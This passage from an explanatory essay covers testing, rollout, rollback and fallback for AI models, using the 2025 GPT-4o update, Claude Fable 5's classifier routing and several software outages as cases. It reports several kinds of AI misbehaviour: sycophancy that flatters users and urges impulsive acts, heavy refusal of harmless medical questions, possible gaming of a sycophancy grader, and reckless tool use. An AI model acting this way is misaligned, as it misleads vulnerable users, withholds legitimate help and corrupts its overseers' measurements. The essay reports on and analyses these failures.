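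This works because, when the versions are identical, Λ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. However long the gambler plays, the average outcome is still £1, so the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. The false-alarm rate therefore can't exceed 5%, however often the engineers look and whenever they stop.

For thumbs-up rates near 50%, the score is approximately

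Λ = √(V / (V + nτ²)) × exp(n²τ²Δ² / (2V(V + nτ²)))

where V is 0.5, n is the number of users in each group, and τ is the typical size of difference the engineers expect. If τ is one point and the candidate holds a steady lead of one point, Λ reaches 20 at about 46,000 users per group. An ordinary p-value would drop below 0.05 at about 19,000, and a team that kept peeking would stop there. If the lead is three points, Λ reaches 20 at about 6,700, far sooner than a test planned for 40,000. A wrong guess for τ costs little. In the researchers' simulations, setting its square ten times too high or too low lengthened the average test by less than 5%.

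Sequential tests control false alarms, but a test that stops early still tends to overstate the size of the difference, because it is more likely to stop when chance has inflated the measured difference. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) proposes a Bayesian alternative, in which the team computes the odds that the versions differ. If the odds are 19 to 1, there is a one in 20 chance that the versions don't differ, no matter how often anyone checked the results. But those odds depend on how likely a difference seemed before the test, which the team has to estimate.

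### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

These methods make the measurement more reliable, but they can't help if the team is measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Sycophancy* means telling users what pleases them. The updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

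OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each update, it tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them. It trained the model with several *reward signals*, scores that training uses to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. OpenAI meant the April update to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

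Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The model's memory of past conversations also increased it in some cases.

The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

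- **Offline tests**, in which the model answers fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of those used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- **A/B tests** on a small number of users seemed to show that they liked the model.
- **Expert testers**, who chat with each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", gave the only warning. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.

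OpenAI had to weigh good test figures against a few people's unfavorable impressions. It launched the model because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

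The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many candidate versions and put the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores into A/B tests. The winner was known inside the company as HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

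The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss it. If they are right, OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as a concern and could have measured it before deciding.

Comparing HH only with the previous version could also have hidden part of the problem. OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known as GG, which the Times reports was also sycophantic. An A/B test measures only the difference between two versions. If every update flatters users slightly more than the last, each test shows a small increase but not the total change across updates.

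### Why a larger test would not have helped

A larger sample reduces the error due to luck, but it does nothing about a measure that rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose the warmer assistant gives worse advice, which would lower its thumbs-up rate by half a point if users judged only the advice. Its flattery raises the rate by two points. The true difference in thumbs-ups is then +1.5 points, and the engineers would see results like these:

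| Users in each group | Typical 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.9 to +5.9 points |
| 40,000 | +0.8 to +2.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | +1.4 to +1.6 points |

Only the smallest test leaves open the possibility that the advice got worse. With a million users, the engineers would measure very precisely how much people enjoy the new version, and they could easily mistake this for how much it helps users.

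The April update to GPT-4o rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, which were also among the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests. A good result therefore partly showed that the training had worked as designed, and was weaker evidence than an independent measure would have been. OpenAI seems to have relied on user preferences before this update. According to press reporting quoted in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, earlier versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on users' choices between pairs of replies had shown little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, but engineers kept using the method because those versions did well with users.

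OpenAI first gave a somewhat different explanation, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer A/B test would have caught the problem if users enjoy the first few compliments and then tire of them, but not if some users go on enjoying flattery that harms them.

Users probably differ in how they respond to a flattering model over time. The most vocal users complained about HH within days. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, other users said that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. The flattering model might have scored even better with these users in a longer test.

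Return visits have a similar weakness. In a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, the Times reports. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. Still, the finding means a rise in daily use isn't good news by itself.

A guardrail that measures the unwanted behaviour directly avoids the problem. The engineers testing the warmer assistant could have a grader check replies from both groups for agreement with false beliefs, and require that the rate not rise by more than a small margin. They would have to think of this before the test, or at least before the decision, and the testers' impressions could have helped them do so. If several testers say that a model feels off, the engineers can ask for examples, write a grader for what the examples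 have in common, and run it on the conversations from the A/B test.

Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule testers' vibe checks. That is fair for this release, but if testers had a veto, a few people's mistaken discomfort with a new tone could block a model that serves users better. Developers could instead use testers' complaints to decide what to measure next.

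### What A/B tests catch

Offline tests also missed GPT-4o's flattery, so OpenAI would not have caught it by relying on those tests alone. Offline tests also can't show how people respond to a model. An assistant may score well on fixed questions yet write answers so long that users stop reading them, or ask so many follow-up questions that users give up. An A/B test can reveal such problems even if no one anticipated them, because it measures what users do.

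An A/B test can also correct a plausible guess. The education company Pearson randomly gave schools one of three versions of its teaching software. Two showed students encouraging messages as they worked on problems, and the third showed none. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems, according to Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. Without the test, Pearson might well have given the messages to everyone. The engineers who want a warmer assistant could be making a similar mistake.

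### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, sometimes add an early "alpha" phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

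The clearest public evidence of change is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in real conversations from early A/B tests, where it was 69% less common with the new model than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

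The April test lacked that last measurement, which counts the unwanted behaviour directly, whether or not users liked it. But the published figures are only relative, so they don't show how common sycophancy still was. And if the A/B measurement used a grader like the one that supplied the training reward, the model could have learned to satisfy the grader, improving its scores more than its honesty.

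In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance on the model, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The company's replay tests in 2026 also count behaviours such as encouraging a user's delusions. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether OpenAI now blocks launches based on testers' impressions, since companies seldom announce releases they have stopped.

The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Such pressure may tempt a company to loosen the margin it has set for sycophancy.

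### Whether users should have a say

The people who tried HH before its release were part of an experiment, and users in such tests seldom know it. Companies that run A/B tests on social media platforms don't ask users for consent and rarely even tell them, according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*. The review says the risk is usually minimal, since most tests compare details such as a message's wording, but it advises more care with sensitive topics or deceptive methods. When people confide in a chatbot, testing its personality is closer to the kind of test that needs more care.

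People who rely on AI for work have a different complaint. If a coding tool gets worse for a week, they can't tell whether a test, a fault or their own instructions caused it. In an online discussion of ramoz's *Please do not A/B test my workflow* (2026), one commenter accepted A/B tests in principle but not tests that make a language model much less effective. Another objected specifically to A/B testing language models, because their results are already hard to reproduce.

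Defenders of A/B tests reply that a company that gives everyone an untested change is also experimenting, only without a control group. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls the tendency to object only to the test the "A/B illusion". *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (Meyer, 2015) summarises the newspaper article in which she and Christopher Chabris brought the term to a wider audience. Users don't consent to a universal change either. With GPT-4o, for example, the A/B test exposed a small number of people to HH, while the launch exposed hundreds of millions.

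Meyer and her colleagues later tested whether people judge this way, in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wanted to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director printed the precautions on every doctor's badge, some that the director put up posters, and some that the director randomly assigned patients to the badge or the poster to compare the two. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badge 3.93 on average, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

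The researchers found the same pattern in six of seven other areas, including self-driving cars and retirement plans, but not for basic income. Healthcare workers reacted much as the public did. In four experiments, the researchers also sorted people's written reasons. Neither the A/B test nor the universal policy was described as having consent, but 18% of those who read about an A/B test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a universal policy.

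Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that most of these results come from a statistical mistake. Suppose a restaurant gives diners a dessert with either milk or peanuts. If 30% of people can't have milk and a different 30% can't have peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that could give them either is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody dislikes experiments.

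The fair comparison is therefore between the experiment and whichever option each person likes less. Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so the critics paired ratings from different people, using new data to estimate how closely one person's two ratings would agree. Across the seven areas in the third study, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the worse options 3.44, so this comparison showed no aversion to experiments. The critics also thought the hospital and medical scenarios had other flaws. For instance, only the director who runs the experiment knowingly withholds one of two possible safeguards from some patients.

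Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) replied in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* that people object to experiments even when they approve of the policies being tested. If so, dislike of one of the options can't fully explain the objections. Researchers disagree about how widely the effect holds. A team led by Nina Mazar reproduced it with the original materials but not consistently in six altered versions, and concluded that it does not generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the team changed too many things at once for anyone to know why the effect was weaker.

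Even if many people judge inconsistently, Meyer's defence of secret tests covers only part of what AI companies do. It applies when both options are acceptable and nobody knows which is better. If a company's own testers suspect that a candidate model flatters people in distress, those conditions no longer hold. The company then needs a stronger justification to give the model to some users without telling them, and an even stronger one to give it to everyone.

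Asking for consent also affects what the engineers can learn. Volunteers differ from other users, and people who know they have the new version may rate it differently. The engineers could instead tell all users that tests take place, let them opt out, and assign the rest at random. The results would then hold only for people who hadn't opted out, but that is probably a much broader group than volunteers. The engineers could also tell participants afterwards which version they had, so that a programmer whose tool had been worse for a week would know to recheck that week's work.

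## Rollback and fallback: keeping the conservative version ready

Suppose the warmer assistant does well in its A/B test and the company gives it to everyone. Three weeks later, a grader shows that it agrees with upset users' false beliefs far more often than the curt assistant did. The engineers want to bring back the curt assistant, which could take an hour or a month depending on what they kept.

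### What a rollback needs

To roll back, developers need a copy of the whole old version, including its weights, system prompt and settings. If they restore the old weights under the new system prompt, they release a third version that nobody has tested. Ordinary software has the same requirement. Cloudflare ended an outage in November 2025 by restoring the last good copy of a configuration file.

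A rollback also requires enough machines to run the old version for all users. When the new version serves 25% of users, the old version's machines serve the other 75%, and a rollback increases their load by a third. If the split is even, a rollback doubles their load. After a full release, those machines have probably been reassigned. Keeping them idle for weeks is expensive, so someone has to decide how long the protection is worth paying for.

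The old version must also be able to handle data that the new one has stored. For example, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Fable 5's replies come with "thinking blocks", which contain a summary of its reasoning or are empty. A customer's software should send these blocks back unchanged while the same model is answering, but a conversation that switches models needs separate handling. The warmer assistant could cause a similar problem if it saved its notes about users in a new format. Its engineers can avoid this by keeping the old format until they no longer expect to roll back.

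Engineers can set a limit in advance, such as a misbehaviour rate twice that of the conservative version, and let whoever is on duty order a rollback without calling a meeting if the experimental version reaches it. The rollback itself also takes time. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 took about 24 hours.

Sometimes an outside order forces a company to withdraw a model. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted twin Mythos 5, the US government placed export controls on both that required barring foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 did not return until July 1. Customers who had kept their software working with an older Claude model could switch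 back to it.

### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes only the replies that come after it, so it does nothing for a user who has already followed bad advice.

Agents make this worse because they act on the world themselves. A company can ask for a mistaken payment back and replace a leaked password, but it cannot recall an email or retrieve copied data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a score for "reckless tool-use", meaning consequential actions that go beyond the user's request and could be hard to reverse. Safeguards have to stop such actions before they run. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to review each one before it runs, pause the ambiguous or high-risk ones for human approval, and block them when no review is available.

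After a rollback, memories saved by the experimental version can pass its faults to the old one. If the warm assistant noted that a user "is right to distrust doctors", the curt assistant will read that note and may build on it. Deleting every memory from those three weeks would also delete useful ones, such as a note about a peanut allergy. The engineers can sort the memories only if each is labeled with the version that wrote it.

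The same label lets engineers find any of the warm assistant's conversations and ratings already in the next model's training data and remove them before training. If training has finished, the surest remedy is to go back to an earlier copy of the weights and train again without them.

### The return of GPT-4o

Users may not accept the loss of an old version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes what followed as "a series of apologies, and a strategic retreat". OpenAI kept GPT-5 but brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* puts the reversal within 24 hours, while Fortune (2026) dates it to some days after the launch. Either way, OpenAI could restore GPT-4o quickly because it still had the model and the machines to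 run it.

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. It then gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. According to OpenAI's help pages, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use it until April 3 inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. Developers kept access through the API for the time being.

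*OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates users' attachment to the model. If it counts free users, who could not select GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher, and 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users is still hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them protested again in February. Fortune reports that during a live podcast appearance by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, one of the hosts said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in.

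The model these users wanted back was more familiar but hardly safer, since it had done far worse than GPT-5 on OpenAI's sycophancy test. The people most attached to an old version may also be the most susceptible to its faults, so keeping it available for them can put them at risk. If OpenAI had announced an end date for the old model when it launched GPT-5 and run both until then, subscribers would have had time to move their work without OpenAI having to reverse its decision.

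### The Simplex architecture

With fallback, both models stay in service and software decides which one answers each request. Control engineers developed a rigorous form of this decades ago. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described a design for industrial systems that have to stay dependable while their owners change them. Lui Sha set out the general idea, the *Simplex architecture*, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

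Sorting a list shows the principle. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, and a short check tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow program that has been proven correct sorts the original list. The final answer is always right, however bad the fast program is, and the slow program limits how long the sort can take.

A machine in motion needs a check that looks ahead, because by the time it has hit something the simple program is no use. Take a warehouse robot driving towards a wall, with a clever controller that plans efficient routes and a simple one that only applies the brakes. Let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *B* the braking rate. The robot can still stop in time as long as

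d ≥ v² / (2B)

This is the *safe region*. The switching software checks the robot every *T* seconds. It has to assume that the clever controller might do the worst thing possible until the next check, which is to accelerate at the maximum rate *A*. It therefore leaves that controller in charge only if

d ≥ vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)² / (2B)

The first two terms are the distance the robot would cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop.

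Suppose the robot moves at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, and has a check every 0.1 seconds. Its stopping distance is 1 metre, but the rule requires 0.205 + 1.1025, or about 1.31 metres. At 1.5 metres from the wall, the clever controller keeps control. If the robot holds its speed, it is 1.3 metres from the wall at the next check, so the brakes take over and stop it with 0.3 metres to spare. If it accelerates instead, the brakes also take over at the next check and stop it with about 0.19 metres to spare. Once the robot has stopped, the rule lets the clever controller take over again.

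This argument holds even if the clever controller performs badly. The guarantee depends on the brakes, the sensors, the timing of the checks and the figure for maximum acceleration, all of which engineers can test. Having two controllers does not by itself make the robot safe. Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarise Sha's finding that dividing effort between different programs can make a system more or less reliable, and that a simple, reliable core matters most.

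### How Claude Fable 5 hands over requests

On paper, Claude Fable 5's deployment has the same three parts: a powerful model, a more conservative one and software that switches between them. *Classifiers*, smaller AI systems trained to categorize text, look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for requests meant for distillation, which is training another model on Fable's outputs. At launch in June 2026, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this happened.

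According to the Anthropic system card, Fable 5.1's check for hacking has two stages. A *probe*, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines what the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. This saves compute because the probe takes less to run than the language model, which examines only a few requests.

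When the classifiers block a request in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers it under a label with its own name, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The rest of the conversation stays with Opus unless the user switches back. Blocked biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while blocked hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8. The classifiers also read saved memories, files and search results, so text that someone else wrote can trigger a switch.

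A day after the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had reversed a policy of covertly limiting Fable 5's use for AI research after a backlash. Anthropic's help page now lists a narrow set of AI development tasks among those that trigger a visible fallback. Hidden restrictions annoy users and also make comparisons unreliable, because testers will attribute the weaker answers to the model.

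According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), in April 2026 OpenAI's coding tool Codex sent requests flagged for hacking to GPT-5.2, an older model that is less capable at hacking, and showed a notice. Repeated flags could move all of a user's requests to that model. With GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's documentation, the company instead runs extra checks while the user waits and may offer a retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and weaker model, which the user can accept or decline. For OpenAI's models with the strongest hacking abilities, the API returns an error or suspends access, and the documentation mentions no fallback model.

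### Where the comparison with Simplex fails

Sensors can measure the distance and speed that the robot's safe region depends on, but the danger of a request often depends on the user's intent, which no classifier can measure. If a defender and an attacker ask for the same weakness in the same program, in the same words, a rule based only on the wording must treat one of them wrongly.

Both systems leave a margin for error. The robot brakes 0.31 metres early for a fixed wall because a calculation shows that it might need that distance. Anthropic has to judge how wide its margin should be, and attackers will keep looking for gaps. It deliberately blocks requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that stopped the technique in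 more than 99% of cases but also flagged a larger number of harmless coding requests.

Nobody has proved that the conservative model, Opus 4.8, gives safe answers either, and it is far too complex for anyone to do so. Anthropic's classifiers fired consistently across all its tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. The company concludes that releasing Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than they already had. That is a sound argument about added risk for the requests the classifiers catch, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was safe enough to begin with. Opus models have their own safeguards and may block a flagged request again. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 also hands flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8.

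### How often the router is wrong

Published figures show more clearly how often Fable 5's classifiers fire than how often they are wrong. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave Fable 5 eight sets of medical questions in July 2026 for *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from other testers. The figures below all predate a large change to the biology classifier in August.

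| Requests | Share refused or diverted |
|---|---|
| Sessions of Anthropic's users at launch | under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index | about 8% |
| MedQA, medical licensing questions | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA, questions about research abstracts | 20.0% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for agents | about 35% |
| RareBench, diagnosis of rare diseases | 99.4% |

Almost all of the medical questions that Fable 5 refused were harmless. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any of the text-only sets. Anthropic had expected Fable 5 to refuse harmless questions, because it launched the model with nearly all biology blocked so that it could release the rest sooner. But the refusals were also inconsistent. In one part of RareBench, Fable 5 answered two of the three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder, and refused the other.

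Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the classifier in August reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, but gives no figure for harmful requests missed. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally fires on dangerous material, but without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser threshold. For hacking, however, the system card reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's test, with fewer false alarms than Fable 5's at launch but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic chose those examples itself, and new attacks may not resemble them. OpenAI's API documentation says only that the company expects its checks to affect a small portion of traffic.

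A false alarm does little harm if the conservative model is nearly as good as the experimental one. Okonkwo and colleagues inadvertently showed this. They saw no sign of Opus 4.8 in any of 1,945 refusals and concluded that the fallback was not operating, which was probably because they used the API, where customers have to turn fallback on. Without fallback, Fable 5 scored 79.7% on MedQA. Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% on the full set, and if it had answered the 222 refused questions with the same accuracy, the combined score would have been about 96%. A false alarm does more harm on harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

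The engineers could build a router for the warmer assistant that sends users who seem both upset and mistaken to the curt version. About 500 of every 100,000 requests would come from such users. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly diverted 3% of everyone else would send 450 of the right requests and 2,985 of the wrong ones to the curt assistant. The extra wrong replies caused by warmth would fall from about 60 to 6. Most of the people diverted would lose only some friendliness, which seems acceptable, but the lonely users for whom the company made the assistant warmer might be among them.

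A router also complicates every comparison between the two versions. If the curt assistant answers the riskiest requests but the log lists those replies under the warm one, the warm one will look safer than it is. In Anthropic's coding tool, testers had to search a separate log to find out which model had done the work. The engineers should record which model wrote each reply, and report the warm assistant's results both with and without the diverted requests.

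## Software failures: changes that bypassed staged rollout

Canaries and staged rollouts protect users only from changes that go through them. Suppose engineers release the warmer assistant in stages, but a colleague then edits a settings file that every server reloads within seconds. A mistake in that file would reach all users before anyone could compare two versions. Mistakes in data or settings caused four outages of this kind at CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare between 2024 and 2025, although all three firms staged their software releases. The broker Knight Capital had a different kind of accident in 2012, when an incomplete staged rollout left old and new code running side by side.

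### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that watches customers' computers for attacks. New versions went first to CrowdStrike's staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sent out *Rapid Response Content*, files that describe suspicious behaviour for the program to look for. It sent 10 to 12 of these a day, each to all customers at once, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes such a file as configuration data and says it "is not code".

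The fault dated from February 2024, when version 7.11 of the program introduced a template for describing a new kind of attack. The template had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed for almost five months because the company's tests and the first four releases that used the template had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a file with a specific pattern in that field. Its checking tool passed the file because the tool was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. When the program tried to read the 21st value, it went past the end of its list and crashed. The program runs inside the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed too.

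CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. An estimated 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, according to the record of a hearing at the U.S. House of Representatives (2024). Staying a version or two behind did not protect computers if the older version was 7.11 or later. Withdrawing the file did not help computers that were already stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting, according to heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster*. Technicians at first had to repair them by hand, and about 99% of the sensors were not back online until July 29.

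CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made the program check the length of its list before reading from it. It also now releases each file in stages, first to a canary group and then to successively larger *rings* of customers, waiting at each ring to collect data.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

A program called Service Control checks that each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's usage limits. On May 29, 2025, Google added a new kind of limit check to it and released the code region by region. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's copy of Google's incident report, says that the faulty part of the code never ran during this rollout because only a certain change to the policy data would trigger it.

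Google made such a change on June 12, and the new data contained blank fields by mistake. Usage limits apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the data to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

The crashes caused errors across Google Cloud, Google's office software and its security products. Google had built an off switch for the new check and finished applying it within 40 minutes. But in one large region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded a database, and recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down Google's status page, which delayed the first public notice by about an hour.

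Google promised to copy such data gradually in future and to put every change to its critical programs behind a *feature flag*, a switch that turns a feature on for chosen groups without a new release. Google says it would have caught this fault in staging if it had used a flag. That seems right only if somebody had also introduced a policy with blank fields while the flag was on for a few internal projects. Otherwise, Google could have turned the feature on in every region without seeing a problem, just as it had released the code. Copying the data gradually is more dependable, because the first region to receive the blank fields would have crashed before the others did.

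### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing its features. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network at once to keep up with new attacks.

On November 18, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the feature file. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that the database then returned duplicate entries, which pushed the file over a limit of 200 features. The software that handles web requests failed when it loaded the file, and most of Cloudflare's core traffic stopped flowing for a time. Service largely recovered about three hours after the first errors, when engineers restored an earlier version of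 the file.

The engineers had been changing the database gradually, but this made the fault harder to diagnose. Every five minutes, the network received a new file, which was bad if the request for the list had reached a part of the database they had already changed and good otherwise. The whole network failed, recovered and failed again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack.

On December 5, Cloudflare was protecting its customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, that React's developers had given the highest severity rating, 10.0 (TechInformed, 2025). Cloudflare's firewall had to examine larger requests, and the company rolled out that change gradually. An internal testing tool did not support the larger size, so engineers turned it off through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. They followed the standard procedure for using a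 kill switch, but Cloudflare (2025) reports that nobody had ever applied the switch to that type of rule. Doing so triggered an error that had been in the older version of the request-handling software for years. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic.

Cloudflare had started to fix its configuration system after the November outage but had not finished. Two weeks after the December outage, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) described the underlying problem. The company released new software first to employees, then to free users and then to growing shares of other customers, with an automatic rollback if anything looked wrong, but it had "not applied that methodology to configuration changes."

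Cloudflare gave its repair work, called "Fail Small", priority over everything else and announced on May 1, 2026, that the work was complete (*Code Orange*, 2026). The main new tool, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, releases it in steps, monitors the network's health and reverses the change if a problem appears. It can handle both a data file like November's and a switch like December's. Cloudflare expects that the November fault would now reach only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is the company's own estimate, but it is believable because the bad file caused errors soon after it arrived.

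### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors that was due to start on August 1, 2012. The code went into a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the accident to a reused flag. Knight chose to activate its new code with a yes-or-no flag on each order, but the same flag had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the step that counted completed trades and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would no longer stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's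 request.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from July 27. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The exchange's programme had not yet begun, so the staged installation could not show Knight how the servers would treat the programme's orders. On August 1, seven servers handled these orders correctly, but the same marker activated Power Peg on the eighth.

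Knight's engineers could not tell what was wrong, and in one attempted fix they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. That left Power Peg on all eight. Incoming orders still carried the marker, so the other seven servers also began to send erroneous orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

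The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it released code, limited its financial exposure and responded to incidents. The SEC wrote in its order that a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the accident.

### Data that changes what a program does

CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare released their programs in stages but sent certain data or settings to everyone at once. Changing a value in a settings file can be as risky as releasing new software, because the new value can make a program run instructions it has never run before. The firms had some reason to treat the two differently, since a settings file contains no program instructions and firms change such files far more often than their software. An AI model's system prompt is also only text,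 so a developer can easily change it with less testing than new weights would get.

Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told Congress that the company now treats these files as code and that he did not believe this was an industry standard, The Record reported. According to heise online, companies customarily released such updates in phases. Google's and Cloudflare's later outages suggest Meyers was right that many firms had the same gap. But CrowdStrike already staged releases of its own program, so it knew how to close the gap.

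### Why earlier successes proved little

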